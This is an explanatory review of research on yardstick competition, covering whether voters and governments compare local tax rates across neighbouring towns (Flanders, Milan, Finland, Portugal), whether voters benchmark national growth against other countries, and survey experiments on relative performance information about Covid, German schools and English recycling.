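Towns offer many more elections than states do. Economists who studied municipal elections in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, from 1982 to 2000 found the pattern Besley and Case were looking for. Governing parties lost support when local tax rates were higher, and did better when rates in neighbouring municipalities were higher. Tax rates are easy to compare across Flemish municipalities because all of them levy a property tax and nearly all levy an income tax, on bases that the national government defines.

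However, Flemish voters were not especially well informed. When an earlier survey asked them to name their municipality's most important taxes, about 61 per cent could name a local tax, and only about half of those, or roughly three voters in ten overall, named the property tax. That may be enough voters to move a vote share by a few points, which fits Salmon's argument that comparison doesn't require most voters to take part.

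*In Search for Yardstick Competition* (Bordignon, Cerniglia and Revelli, 2002) found no such effect in 97 towns near Milan that held elections between 1998 and 2000. It examined the local property tax, which voters could hardly miss because most Italians own their homes and pay it. They have also elected their mayors directly since 1993, so they know whom to blame. Yet a property tax rate one-tenth of a percentage point higher was associated with a loss of only 0.7 points in the governing coalition's vote share. An increase of the same size in neighboring towns was associated with a loss of 0.6 points, where the theory predicts a gain. The standard errors were about 2 and 3.5 points.

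When Bordignon and colleagues used only the part of each tax rate that local conditions did not explain, the estimates had the predicted signs (a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 1.1) but were just as imprecise. With so few towns, the study could have missed an effect of several points. Rates in adjoining towns were also similar, so few towns were out of line with their neighbours. The study had no data on the quality of services, so it could not distinguish a town that charged more and provided more from one that wasted the money.

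A 2007 reform let every Portuguese municipality levy a tax of up to 1.5 per cent on business profits, replacing an earlier surcharge. In *Tax Mimicking in Local Business Taxation*, Lopes da Fonseca (2017) studied municipalities that had not levied the earlier surcharge. She found that the new tax had no significant effect on whether the governing party won re-election in 2009 or 2013, or on its margin of victory. This is limited evidence against the idea that voters compare governments, because the tax fell on firms rather than directly on voters and raised only about 2 per cent of the average municipal budget.

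Some voters in some places probably do compare their taxes with those in neighbouring jurisdictions when they vote, but the election records don't settle the question, and nobody has established how many votes this changes. The Flemish study found an effect, and the US estimates point the same way but are imprecise. The Italian and Portuguese studies found no effect, in settings where a modest one could easily have been missed.

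### Why neighbouring taxes move together

Most research has looked at governments instead, asking whether towns set taxes in response to their neighbours. Economists usually estimate an equation of this form:

home tax = β × (average of neighbours' taxes) + effects of local conditions + unexplained part

*Tax competition among local governments* (Lyytikäinen, 2011) cites a list of nearly twenty studies that estimate how much a town raises its tax rate when its neighbours raise theirs by one point. The median estimate was 0.4 points, and most fell between 0.2 and 0.6. Many economists have taken such figures as evidence of yardstick competition.

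But neighbouring towns' taxes would move together even if no voter compared them. A common shock such as higher fuel prices raises costs in every town, and tax competition can push a town to cut its business tax after a neighbour does. A mayor may see a parking charge work well next door and copy it. If one town hires more police and burglars move on to the next, that town has to spend more on police too. People who want similar services also tend to live near each other.

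Two neighbouring towns may also respond to each other's taxes, and a simple correlation cannot separate the two responses. Researchers usually deal with this by predicting the taxes of a town's neighbours from characteristics such as the ages and incomes of the neighbours' residents, then testing whether the town's own taxes follow the predictions. This works only if those characteristics have no other connection with the town's taxes. They often have one, because people choose where to live partly for the taxes and services, and families moving between adjoining towns make their populations alike.

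Besley and Case's estimates depend heavily on the method. In their joint estimates, an extra dollar on neighbours' taxes went with about 15 cents more at home in the income-tax data (standard error 6 cents) and about 7 cents more in the longer series (standard error 4 cents). When they predicted neighbours' taxes from state characteristics, the estimates rose to 65 cents (standard error 36 cents) and 27 cents (standard error 22 cents). The income-tax estimate ranged from 25 to 75 cents depending on which characteristics they used.

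The joint estimates also fit the theory poorly. If a tax rise in neighbouring states cancels the electoral damage of an equal rise at home, a governor whose neighbours raise taxes by a dollar can raise them by nearly a dollar without hurting their chances of re-election. Governors raised them by 7 to 15 cents for each dollar. Besley and Case tested whether the two sets of numbers could be the same, as their model requires, and rejected this at the 10 per cent level but not at the stricter 5 per cent level. They still consider the results broadly consistent with the model. It would be as fair to say that governors respond much less than they should or that the election estimates are too high.

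An absence of copying would not refute the theory either. Bordignon and colleagues point out that neighbouring taxes become less alike when comparison leads bad rulers to stop pretending to be good. Similar taxes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for yardstick competition. A better test must include something that only yardstick competition would affect.

### Mayors who cannot run again

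Elections are an obvious possible explanation for why neighbouring towns set similar taxes. A mayor who copies the neighbours' taxes to please voters should stop when there is no next election, whereas fuel prices and firms that can easily relocate affect all mayors, whether or not they can run again. Italian mayors may not serve more than two terms in a row, so at any time some can run again and others cannot.

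Bordignon and colleagues used this rule to study the business property tax in 143 adjoining towns near Milan in 2000. They first removed the part of each rate that population, age structure, income and other local conditions could explain. Voters who know that their town has had a flood will not blame the mayor for the repair bill, so a mayor should worry only about the part of the tax that local conditions don't explain. In towns whose mayor could run again, this unexplained part was correlated with that of neighbouring towns, with a coefficient of 0.47. Where the mayor faced a term limit, the coefficient was 0.14, not distinguishable from zero.

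This is the most direct evidence that local governments copy taxes for electoral reasons, but it is weaker than it looks from the two estimates alone. Their standard errors are about 0.19 and 0.24. The estimates differ by 0.33, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced it. The study shows copying among mayors who could run again, but it doesn't firmly show that those who couldn't copied less.

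The same study's comparison of secure and less secure mayors is weaker still. Bordignon and colleagues report that mayors who had won more than half of the vote in the first round ignored their neighbours' tax rates, as expected if they felt safe. But the estimated response was 0.29 for these mayors and 0.33 for the less secure ones, and the first figure is not significant only because its margin of error is very large.

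Mayors who could not run again also kept taxes down in election years, which pure self-interest cannot explain. The economists attribute this to party discipline, since the party has to face voters even when the mayor doesn't. If that's right, a term limit removes only part of the electoral threat, and the test understates the threat's effect.

US term limits provide similar but rougher evidence. In their longer series, Besley and Case found that taxes were about 7 dollars per person higher when the law barred the governor from running again, with a standard error of about 5 dollars. A selfish governor might raise taxes in that position, but so might a responsible one who waits for the only safe time to make a necessary increase. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), which covers governors from 1950 to 1986, finds that taxes and spending responded to a binding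 term limit when a Democrat was in office. So elections affect the taxes governors set, at least in one party, but this does not establish that comparison with other states is the reason.

The Milan study has tax rates for a single year, so it can't show whether comparison grows or fades as voters get used to it. That would require following the same places through several elections. Padovano and Petrarca's *A comprehensive test of yardstick competition exploiting an italian natural experiment* examines whether Italian mayors' tax decisions affect their re-election, whether mayors watch their neighbours when an election is due, and whether voters become more or less alert to nearby decisions from one election to the next.

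### Tax rises imposed from outside

Another way to separate copying from shared conditions is to find neighbours whose taxes changed for a reason unconnected with local circumstances. One such change happened in Finland, where the central government sets the range within which municipalities choose their property tax rates. In 2000 it raised the minimum general rate from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent and the minimum rate on homes from 0.1 to 0.22 per cent. About 40 per cent of municipalities had a general rate below the new minimum, and about 30 per cent had a rate on homes below the new minimum for homes.

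The Finnish government's new minimum therefore forced the neighbours of some municipalities to raise taxes sharply, while other municipalities saw little change around them. Lyytikäinen compared the two groups in a sample of 411 municipalities. He also repeated the comparison without the municipalities that the minimum had forced to raise their own taxes, because they had not freely chosen their rates.

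Lyytikäinen found no response to neighbours' tax rates. When neighbours' general rate rose by one point, a municipality's own rate rose by an estimated 0.05 points in the full sample and fell by 0.09 points among municipalities that were free to choose their rate. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, and allowing up to five years for a reaction made no difference. The estimates are precise enough to rule out the responses of 0.4 or 0.5 points common in earlier work, though those for the tax on homes are less conclusive. Lyytikäinen also applied the standard methods to Finnish data, and the comparison suggested that they tend to exaggerate how much governments respond.

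*Minimum Tax Rates and Tax Competition* (Lyytikäinen, 2024), a later study of Finland, complicates this. It again found that forced increases in business property taxes had no effect on neighbours' rates under the old system of sharing revenue between rich and poor municipalities. After a reform gave municipalities more to gain from attracting business, neighbours showed some sign of following. That looks more like competition for firms than comparison by voters. Forced increases in the tax on homes seem to have led to lower rates in neighbouring municipalities four years later, which is the opposite of copying.

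The German case has a similar design. In 2003 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia changed how it shared money among its municipalities, which led them to raise business and property taxes. The change did not apply across the border in Lower Saxony. Baskaran (2014), in *Identifying local tax mimicking with administrative borders and a policy reform*, found no sign that Lower Saxon municipalities along that border reacted to their neighbours' higher taxes. An earlier version, *Identifying local tax mimicking*, also applied the traditional method, which uses neighbours' demographic, political and economic characteristics, and found strong evidence of copying in the same case. This is a serious problem for the older literature, most of which relies on that method.

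Isen's 2014 study of Ohio is the third in this group. According to Lopes da Fonseca, it also used variation from outside, found no interaction between local governments, and found that the conventional approach overestimates it.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that governments automatically copy their neighbours' taxes, but weaker evidence against yardstick competition. In the theory, voters take a high tax next door as a sign that costs are high at home too. A tax rise ordered by the central government, or prompted by a change in grants, is not a sign of high costs. Finnish voters who knew about the new minimum therefore had no reason to think better of their own council when its neighbours complied. Only voters who looked at the rates without asking why they had changed would have become more tolerant. Studying tax changes with outside causes makes it easier to isolate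 the effect of neighbours' taxes, but it also removes most of the information that voters are supposed to use.

Lopes da Fonseca has a different objection, which is that the three studies look at places that a reform affected only through their neighbours and do not check whether opposing motives cancelled out. She points to two other studies with outside variation that did find responses, one along US state borders and one along the language border in Switzerland, though both concern competition for mobile taxpayers or firms.

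Her own study used the Portuguese reform, which made the new business tax available to every municipality at once. Of the 278 municipalities on the mainland, 161 had already levied the old surcharge, and nearly all of these switched to the new tax. She excluded them and studied the remaining 117, which had to decide whether to start levying the tax. Only some of the 117 bordered a municipality that had levied the surcharge.

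By 2010, municipalities that bordered an experienced one in the same district were 14 per cent more likely than the others to levy the tax, and their rates were almost 0.2 points higher. For municipalities whose centres lay within 10 kilometres of an experienced one, the difference in the first year was 27 per cent. This difference had disappeared by 2012 because the more distant municipalities had caught up.

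Lopes da Fonseca found no significant evidence of competition for firms, competition through spending, spillovers or learning. She found that the mayors who followed their neighbours were mostly those who had won comfortably the last time, while those who had won narrowly tended not to. She concludes that electoral worries influenced the mayors and that this was a short-lived form of yardstick competition.

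Her interpretation is plausible but fits poorly with the Milan study, where mayors facing a competitive election were thought to be the ones who copied. The two can be reconciled if copying meant different things in the two places. Near Milan, a nervous mayor might stay close to the neighbours to avoid standing out. In Portugal, copying the neighbours meant introducing a new tax, and only a mayor with votes to spare would risk it. If so, the neighbours' example made a new tax easier to defend and did nothing to restrain taxation.

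### Which governments respond to which

Nearly all of these studies assume that the right benchmark for a government is its neighbors. Besley and Case chose bordering states because they expected neighbors to face similar shocks and share news media. If governors also or instead watch states further away, estimates based on the average of bordering states could be too high or too low.

*Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data* (de Paula, Rasul and Souza, 2020) reanalyses the US data without the assumption. It estimates the connections between the 48 mainland states from the tax changes themselves, using taxes from 1962 to 2015. This is difficult because there are 2,256 possible one-way links between the states, and 53 years of data supply only 2,544 observations. The method therefore penalises complexity, keeping only links that help to explain the data. In simulations where the researchers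 knew the true network, it recovered most of the real links even from short records.

The estimated network has fewer links than the map has shared borders, and some states influence others that are not their neighbours. It is also much less clustered (0.026, against 0.194 for the map), meaning that two states linked to a third are rarely linked to each other, whereas two neighbours of the same state often share a border. Influence often runs in only one direction. Delaware, a small state known for low taxes, has an outsized effect on others.

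The method identifies which states' taxes move with which others', but this doesn't establish that voters compare those states. Delaware could matter because voters elsewhere envy its taxes, or because firms elsewhere threaten to move there. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and De Paula and colleagues consider both possible.

Researchers have also looked for yardstick competition in countries where local elections do little to discipline officials. Mouaha, Ndikwa and Abba Yadou (2026), in *Yardstick Competition and Spatial Spillovers of Economic Infrastructure*, examined spending on roads and similar works in Cameroon's ten regions from 2015 to 2018. They propose that the central government compares the regions and rewards those that outperform the others. When neighbouring regions spent 10 per cent more, a region spent about 0.35 to 0.44 per cent more.

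This is weak evidence. The study has only 160 observations, from ten regions over sixteen quarters, and the effect is tiny even if it is real. The study does not directly measure whether the central government rewarded regions for their relative performance, which is the proposed mechanism. Roads cross regional borders, so neighbours have practical reasons to build at the same time. The central government also supplies more than 80 per cent of municipal resources, so its own budget decisions could move spending in several regions together. Even with better data, the study would be of little use for judging yardstick voting, because it concerns spending rather than taxes, and officials rather than voters.

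Governments sometimes respond to their neighbours' taxes, but probably much less than the usual estimate of 0.4 implies, and often for reasons unrelated to voters. Only the Milan and Portuguese studies link the response to the mayor's own electoral position, and both leave room for doubt. There is therefore stronger evidence that some voters compare governments than that comparison makes governments tax less.

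## Election records: national growth compared with growth abroad

The records of US governors give clearer evidence that voters compare incomes than that they compare taxes. National elections allow a similar test across many countries. Growth and unemployment also get more news coverage than the next town's property tax.

*Benchmarking across Borders* (Kayser and Peress, 2012) begins with the observation that voters often punish their government when their country's economy shrinks alone, but do so much less often when many economies shrink together. Voters might be making allowances for a shared shock. They might also prefer a familiar government in a worldwide crisis, which wouldn't require them to compare their economy with others.

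The two political scientists split each country's unemployment and its growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces, into an international part and a domestic part. If an economy grows by 1 per cent while economies abroad grow by 3 per cent, the international part of its growth is 3 and the domestic part is −2. They then estimated how strongly each part was related to the incumbents' share of the vote.

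Kayser and Peress found that incumbents in a wide variety of democracies gained votes when national growth exceeded the international benchmark and lost votes when it fell short. The domestic part of growth affected votes more than the international part did, and up to twice as much as total national growth. This suggests that earlier research underestimated how much the economy affects elections. Kayser and Peress also split unemployment into domestic and international parts, but their claim about voters concerns growth.

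The split works best for small countries, which have little influence on growth elsewhere. It works less well for the United States, whose economy is large enough to slow growth in other countries. If an American government caused a recession that spread abroad, subtracting foreign growth would leave part of the damage out of its record and make the government look better than it deserved.

### What the test has to show

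The test fits in one equation:

vote = a + b × (home growth − foreign growth) + c × foreign growth

Here "vote" is the incumbents' share and a is the share they would get if growth were zero everywhere. If voters judge only by comparison, b is positive and c is zero, because growth shared by every country wins the government no votes. If voters ignore other countries, b equals c, and foreign growth drops out of the equation. If voters make some allowance for conditions abroad, c should fall between zero and b.

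Suppose a is 40 per cent, b is 1, and the home economy has grown by 1 per cent. The table gives the incumbents' vote share when foreign economies are booming and when they are shrinking.

| Foreign growth | Pure comparison (c = 0) | Partial comparison (c = 0.5) | No comparison (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 39.5% | 41% |
| −2% | 43% | 42% | 41% |

If a government's record at home stays the same, a slump abroad gains it 5 points when voters judge only by comparison with other countries, and nothing when they never compare. But b is 1 in every column, so we can't tell from b which kind of voter we have.

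### The challenge and the reply

This is the core of the objection in Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville, in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?* The equation can be rearranged without changing its predictions:

vote = a + b × home growth + (c − b) × foreign growth

In this form, b is the effect of home growth when foreign growth stays the same. The conventional theory, in which voters look only at their own economy, also predicts that b is positive, so a strong effect of relative growth is not evidence that voters compare countries. Evidence of comparison would be a negative c − b, which means that at any given rate of home growth, incumbents do worse when other countries grow faster.

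Arel-Bundock and colleagues re-examined prominent published studies and concluded that the available evidence does not support the idea that voters judge their country's performance against its own past or against other countries.

Researchers could read the same estimates in opposite ways. If b is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, and c is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, only b is clearly above zero, which looks like evidence of comparison. But the difference between them is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.36 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance, as with the two groups of mayors near Milan.

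One of the 2012 findings is harder to dismiss on these grounds. If voters ignored foreign growth, relative growth and plain national growth should have about the same effect in the same elections, since b would equal c. Kayser and Peress found that relative growth had up to twice the effect. Suppose that when home growth is one point higher, foreign growth is typically half a point higher. An analysis that leaves out foreign growth would then estimate the effect of home growth as

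b + 0.5 × (c − b)

This is half of b only when c is zero, meaning that voters judge purely by comparison. The reported ratio therefore suggests that voters compare. However, it is the largest of the ratios found, and it is very uncertain because both estimates behind it are uncertain.

Kayser and Peress replied in 2021 with an updated set of elections and maintained that voters do compare. The more recent elections ought to help somewhat, because the test needs large changes in foreign growth and the 2008 financial crisis reduced growth in most rich countries at once. But twenty countries that vote in the same slump provide twenty observations of home growth and not much more than one of foreign growth, since nearly all of them face the same world economy. The estimate of c therefore depends on a small number of international booms and slumps, and anything else unusual about those years can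 distort it.

The dispute doesn't affect the older finding that growth at home helps incumbents. It is also still reasonable to guess that voters partly compare growth at home with growth abroad, since governments often survive worldwide recessions. The stronger claim, that voters mostly disregard growth their country shares with others, would be supported only if foreign growth clearly hurt incumbents, and the two sides disagree about whether the records show that.

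### Choosing the foreign benchmark

Average growth around the world may be a poor match for the benchmark voters use. Danes are more likely to compare Denmark with Sweden than with Japan. If researchers use the wrong benchmark, they will tend to underestimate the effect of foreign growth on votes.

In his thesis, *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2018), the political scientist Brandon Beomseob Park used news media in 22 languages to identify the countries with which the press in 33 democracies compared their own. Incumbents won more votes when their economy grew faster than those of the comparison countries, and fewer when it grew more slowly. Relatively poor economic performance also made some people indifferent to politics, so they did not vote. Abstaining hurts a failing government less than switching to the opposition does, so this may weaken the effect of an unfavourable comparison.

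Park (2023), in *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting?*, applied the method to 156 elections in 29 countries since the 1980s. Many political scientists expect trade to weaken the link between the economy and the vote, because growth in an open economy depends more on trading partners and less on the government, and so is weaker evidence of the government's competence. Park argues that this view overlooks voters' ability to compare their economy with others. Openness brings them more news from abroad, and it exposes countries to more of the same shocks, whose effects a comparison can filter out.

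His formula for this argument subtracts one country's variance from the other's, but a voter who compares two countries faces the variance of the difference between them, which depends on how closely their shocks move together. The argument still works once the formula is corrected. Suppose each government's competence has variance 1. In a closed economy, let outside shocks also have variance 1 and be uncorrelated between countries. In an open economy, let them have variance 4 and a correlation of 0.9. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure comes from the home government's competence.

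| | Home growth alone | Gap between home and foreign growth |
|---|---|---|
| Closed economies | 50% | 25% |
| Open economies | 20% | 36% |

Like comparing towns' tax bills, comparing national growth with growth abroad helps voters judge a government only when the places share enough of the same shocks. As economies have become more open, voters can learn less about their government from national growth alone and more from comparing it with growth abroad.

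As this would predict, Park found that relative growth had a larger effect on the incumbents' vote in more open economies, and that the effect fell to zero in countries that traded little. He also found that the gap between home growth and growth in the benchmark countries was no smaller in open economies, so voters there still had differences to judge by.

These results fit the theory well, but the objection from Arel-Bundock and colleagues applies to them too. If relative growth has a larger effect in countries that trade more, voters there could be comparing their country with others more, or they could be responding more to growth at home. The second possibility would be odd if openness makes home growth less informative, although voters may not know that it does. Separating the two explanations would require showing that foreign growth harms incumbents more in open countries than in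 closed ones.

### Making allowances or picking the winner

Election records can't show how an individual voter reaches a judgement. Hart and Matthews (2022), in *Unmasking Accountability*, studied this with simulated voting tasks, in which people judged an incumbent whose results depended partly on forces outside the incumbent's control. They tested whether voters respond to results regardless of their cause (blind retrospection), give results less weight when outside forces had a large part in them (rational discounting), or reward an incumbent for doing better than a peer (benchmarking).

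Suppose a world slump shrinks every economy by 2 per cent. The home government's mistakes add another 1 point, so its economy shrinks by 3 per cent. A foreign government makes worse mistakes, and its economy shrinks by 5 per cent. A blind voter blames the home government for all 3 points. A voter who discounts for the slump blames the government less, because the slump did most of the harm, but has no reason to reward it. A benchmarking voter rewards the home government because its economy did 2 points better than the foreign one.

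Across five experiments, people consistently benchmarked, both in the information they looked for and in how they used it, and in both easy and hard tasks. They rewarded incumbents who outperformed a peer, whether or not those incumbents were capable, and generally kept doing so when they could get information that made the incumbent's competence clearer. In later work, Hart and Matthews (2023) again found that people regularly benchmark when the results they see mix several influences.

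This is good evidence that comparison comes naturally to people, which the election records could not establish. But people tended to use the comparison poorly, treating an incumbent who beat a bad peer as a good one even when better evidence was available. If voters do the same in real elections, an incompetent government is most likely to stay in office when they compare it with a worse one.

Comparison was also easier in the experiments than it usually is, because participants could see or ask for a peer's results. Most voters could not say how fast a neighbouring country's economy grew last year.

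### Comparison by way of the news

Voters may respond to relative growth without knowing how fast other economies are growing. Kayser and Peress's tests suggested that their result did not come from well-informed voters comparing countries directly, and they attribute it to "pre-benchmarking" by the media. A newspaper might describe growth of 1 per cent as feeble when nearby economies are growing by 3 per cent, and as resilient when those economies are shrinking. Readers who pick up only the tone would then vote much as if they had made the comparison themselves. Park cites a 2018 study by Fortunato and colleagues that fits this account. It found that Americans' views of their national economy depended on how it compared with economies that the media treated as similar.

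For this to work, the tone of the news has to be reasonably accurate. In *Does the media cover the economy accurately?* (2021), Kayser and Peress used automated text analysis on more than two million articles about three economic indicators, drawn from one left-leaning and one right-leaning newspaper in each of 16 rich countries. They found that the tone of most mainstream papers followed the economy. Papers also wrote more about the economy when the news was bad, according to *How biased are the media really?*, a summary by Hertie School, the Berlin university where Kayser works.

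Pre-benchmarking requires the tone of news coverage to become gloomier when foreign growth rises and home growth stays the same. A tone that follows the economy is not enough to show this, because a newspaper that reported home growth accurately and never mentioned another country would also have such a tone.

Kayser and Peress (2026), in *Do Voters Respond to the Economy or to News Reporting*, used three million newspaper articles from 15 developed countries to estimate how much of the economy's effect on votes runs through the tone of the news. About 30 per cent of the effect of growth ran through tone. The effect of unemployment was direct, perhaps because people notice when friends and relatives lose their jobs, whereas hardly anyone can observe GDP.

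The 30 per cent figure puts a limit on pre-benchmarking by newspapers. Take the most favourable case, in which their tone depends entirely on relative growth, and suppose that the other 70 per cent of the effect comes from voters who consider only growth at home. With a total effect of 1, the influence of growth on the vote is

0.7 × home growth + 0.3 × (home growth − foreign growth)

which is the same as

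1 × (home growth − foreign growth) + 0.7 × foreign growth

So b is 1 and c is 0.7, which is much closer to no comparison than to pure comparison. In the earlier example, a swing in foreign growth from 3 per cent to −2 per cent would add 1.5 points to the incumbents' vote instead of 5. Newspapers could explain a modest amount of comparison, but not the large effect reported in 2012. For a larger effect, voters would have to get comparisons from somewhere else, such as television, opposition politicians or their own knowledge of other countries.

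Voters who rely on newspapers to compare national growth with growth abroad also rely on the newspapers' judgement, including about which countries to mention. Kayser and Peress found that incumbents' election results were related to how far reporting departed from the real state of the economy, though less than people sometimes suppose. They describe one election that the reporting probably decided and another that it probably did not.

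## Experiments: what people do when shown a comparison

Hart and Matthews used simulated incumbents to test comparison. Other researchers have used real governments and real figures, randomly choosing who sees a comparison and who sees a different one or none.

### Assigned and chosen benchmarks

For *Endogenous Benchmarking and Government Accountability* (2023), Becher, Brouard and Stegmueller surveyed 3,765 people in France, Germany and the UK in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. A quarter read a short news item that compared their country favourably with another, and a quarter read one that compared it unfavourably. In the UK, the favourable item reported that Britain had a stricter lockdown than the Netherlands, which had about 20 per cent more deaths per head. The unfavourable item reported that Britain lagged behind Germany in testing. The other half saw both headlines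 and chose which item to read.

Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that their government had handled the virus better than most other countries. Among people who could not choose which item to read, those who read the favourable one gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.13. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. The difference had the same sign in each country taken alone, but was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

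The 0.30 points are the difference between good news and bad news, so each item on its own may have changed opinion by less. The two items also covered different subjects. A British reader who learned that testing was slow might have rated the government lower even if the item had not mentioned Germany. The result shows that news about relative performance affects opinion, but not how much of the effect comes from the comparison.

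Of the people who could choose, about two-thirds picked the unfavourable headline. Their choices also depended on what they already thought of the government. A person more satisfied with the country's leader than 90 per cent of the sample was 18 percentage points more likely to pick the favourable one than a person of average satisfaction. The difference was 23 points in France, 12 in the UK and 7 in Germany. The headlines carried no party labels, so people were choosing by content alone.

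Becher and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, meaning that people look for information that supports what they already believe. Supporters of a government might instead find good news about it more credible. The researchers consider this second explanation less likely because the headlines named no source, though a headline can seem more or less believable without one. Under either explanation, supporters and opponents judge the same government by different benchmarks.

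A single choice does little harm. Of two groups whose satisfaction differed by two standard deviations, the more satisfied group was 27 percentage points more likely to choose the favourable item. If that item raises ratings by 0.30 points relative to the other on the 0 to 10 scale, the choice widens the gap between the groups' ratings by only about 0.08 points. Self-selection would matter more if people made similar choices every day, but the experiment did not test this.

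A second experiment, with 2,035 people in France in March 2021, better isolated the effect of the comparison. Everyone saw a table of vaccination rates in France and four other countries. The other four countries depended on which of three tables a person saw, but the French figure did not. France came first in the table with Canada, Austria, South Korea and Australia, last in the one with the United States, the UK, Denmark and Spain, and in the middle in the third. Anyone who chooses the comparison countries, including a government, can therefore choose where a country ranks.

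Seeing France first instead of third made almost no difference to people's ratings of the government. Seeing France last instead of third lowered ratings by about 0.35 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. So when only the benchmark changed, the evidence for an effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

Before seeing the table, the French participants chose between a neutral headline and either a favourable or an unfavourable one. Strong supporters of the president avoided bad news more than they sought good news. Compared with people of average satisfaction, they were 27 points less likely to choose the unfavourable headline over the neutral one, and about 10 points more likely to choose the favourable one.

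### Deaths in one country and in ten

Allen and Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), in *Worst of the Bunch*, also kept the home country's figures the same and changed only the comparison. In July 2020 they divided 2,917 people in the UK into three groups. One saw no graph, one saw a graph of total Covid deaths in the UK, and one saw the same graph with lines for nine other European countries, all of which had fewer deaths. Everyone then rated the government's handling of the pandemic. The group that saw all ten countries rated it 0.09 standard deviations lower than the group that saw the UK alone (standard error 0.03).

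Neither group's ratings differed reliably from those of people who saw no graph. Among people with average trust in government, those who saw the graph of the UK alone rated the government about 0.06 standard deviations higher than those who saw no graph, and those who saw the graph of ten countries rated it about 0.04 lower. So more than half of the gap between the two groups came from people thinking better of the government after seeing only the UK's deaths.

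The researchers had expected a death toll of more than 40,000 to lower ratings with or without a comparison. They attribute the opposite result to the British line having levelled off, which looked like success when officials were urging everyone to "flatten the curve". The other countries' lines had levelled off too, so people who could see them had less reason to credit the British government, which is how comparison is supposed to filter out a common shock.

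The nine countries were an imperfect benchmark because the graph showed total deaths rather than deaths per head, which makes a country with a large population look worse. People who knew this could have discounted the comparison, but the average response suggests that many did not.

People with high trust in government lowered their ratings more than others after seeing either graph. Allen and Ahlstrom-Vij suggest that these people expected more and were more disappointed. People with little trust may also have had less room to lower their ratings, which were already low. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so the result is more useful as a hypothesis than as a finding.

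### German schools and politicians

In *Transparency and Policy Competition*, Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation for schools in Germany, where each of the 16 states runs its own education system. In the summer of 2020 they surveyed 10,325 citizens and 557 members of the state parliaments. They first asked everyone to guess where their own state ranked in a recent mathematics test of ninth-grade pupils.

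| State's test results | Average error of citizens | Average error of parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 2.2 places too low | 0.8 places too low |
| Average | 1.1 places too low | 2.2 places too low |
| Below average | 2.6 places too high | 0.9 places too high |

This pattern arises partly because people in the top state can only guess too low and people in the bottom state can only guess too high. But the errors were large enough to matter, since about a quarter of the parliamentarians put their state in the wrong half of the ranking even though they vote on its education laws. The well-informed ruler in the formal models is therefore an idealisation.

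The researchers then told some citizens their state's true rank, showed others the full ranking, and offered others a link to the same information. The table gives the percentage satisfied with their state's education policy. Each figure in the last two columns is the figure for people who received no information plus the estimated effect.

| State's test results | No information | Told own state's rank | Offered a link to own state's rank |
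|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | 58 | 82 | 69 |
| Average | 43 | 61 | 55 |
| Below average | 40 | 24 | 35 |

Satisfaction was 18 points higher in the above-average states than in the below-average ones when people weren't told the rank, and 58 points higher when they were. The information raised satisfaction by about half a standard deviation in the above-average states and lowered it by about a third of a standard deviation in the below-average ones. These effects were several times larger than those in the pandemic experiments.

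One likely reason is that people in 2020 had already seen many comparisons in the news of how countries were coping with Covid, so one more made little difference, whereas German state test results get little attention. The questions also differed. Blesse and colleagues asked about education policy just after showing people a school ranking, while participants in the pandemic studies saw one fact about testing or deaths and then answered questions about the government's whole response.

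In the German experiment, satisfaction changed even among people who had guessed their state's rank correctly, so some of the effect may not have come from learning anything new. The information probably made them think more about test results when they answered the next question, and that influence could fade soon after the survey.

People who saw all 16 ranks responded much like people who saw only their own state's. They seem to have cared about their state's overall position, not about any particular neighbour. That makes a ranking easy to use, but also easy to misread, because it doesn't account for differences between the states' pupils. A state with many children who are still learning German could have good schools and still rank low.

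About 60 per cent of the people who were offered a link clicked on it, and the effects were roughly half as large as when the researchers gave people the information directly. Whether people clicked hardly depended on how well the state had done. Becher and colleagues did find self-selection, probably because their headlines revealed whether the news was good or bad. The German link did not, so people could not tell in advance whether they would want to avoid the comparison.

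Blesse and colleagues also asked whether Germany should test pupils every two years and publish the results by state. Among citizens who received no information, 78 per cent supported the idea, as did 76 per cent of parliamentarians. Citizens guessed that only 46 per cent of their parliamentarians would support it.

Citizens underestimated politicians' stated support for publishing results, but they may have been right to doubt how firm that support was. The researchers told some of the parliamentarians whether their state was in the better or worse half of the ranking. This raised support for publishing results by 10 points among those from the better half. The effect was about 20 points lower among those from the worse half, implying that their support fell by about 10 points. Among citizens, learning their state's rank raised support in both groups, by 7 points in above-average states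 and 5 points in below-average ones.

### Absolute and relative figures

*Does Performance Information about Public Services Affect Citizens' Perceptions* (James and Moseley, 2014) compared two ways of reporting a government's results, on their own and relative to other governments' results, in two English districts in 2010. One district recycled 58 per cent of its household waste, among the top 5 per cent of councils. The other recycled 23 per cent and was in the bottom 5 per cent. The researchers recruited 332 residents of the first district and 292 of the second in local town centres. In each district, they told one group the recycling rate, a second the council's position in the national league table, a third both, and a fourth neither.

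Residents only partly revised their beliefs when given bad news. In the low-recycling district, people given no information guessed that the council recycled 38 per cent of waste. People who had just read that the figure was 23 per cent still answered about 30 on average. Similarly, reading the council's league position moved people's estimates of its rank a little less than halfway to the truth.

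Satisfaction with the service changed less than these beliefs did. On a five-point scale, learning of the low recycling rate reduced satisfaction by 0.26 points, which was only marginally significant, and learning of the low league position reduced it by 0.18, which was not significant. In the high-recycling district, neither kind of good news raised satisfaction. With groups of 73 to 83 people, the study could have missed modest effects, but it found no sign that relative figures influence satisfaction more than absolute ones.

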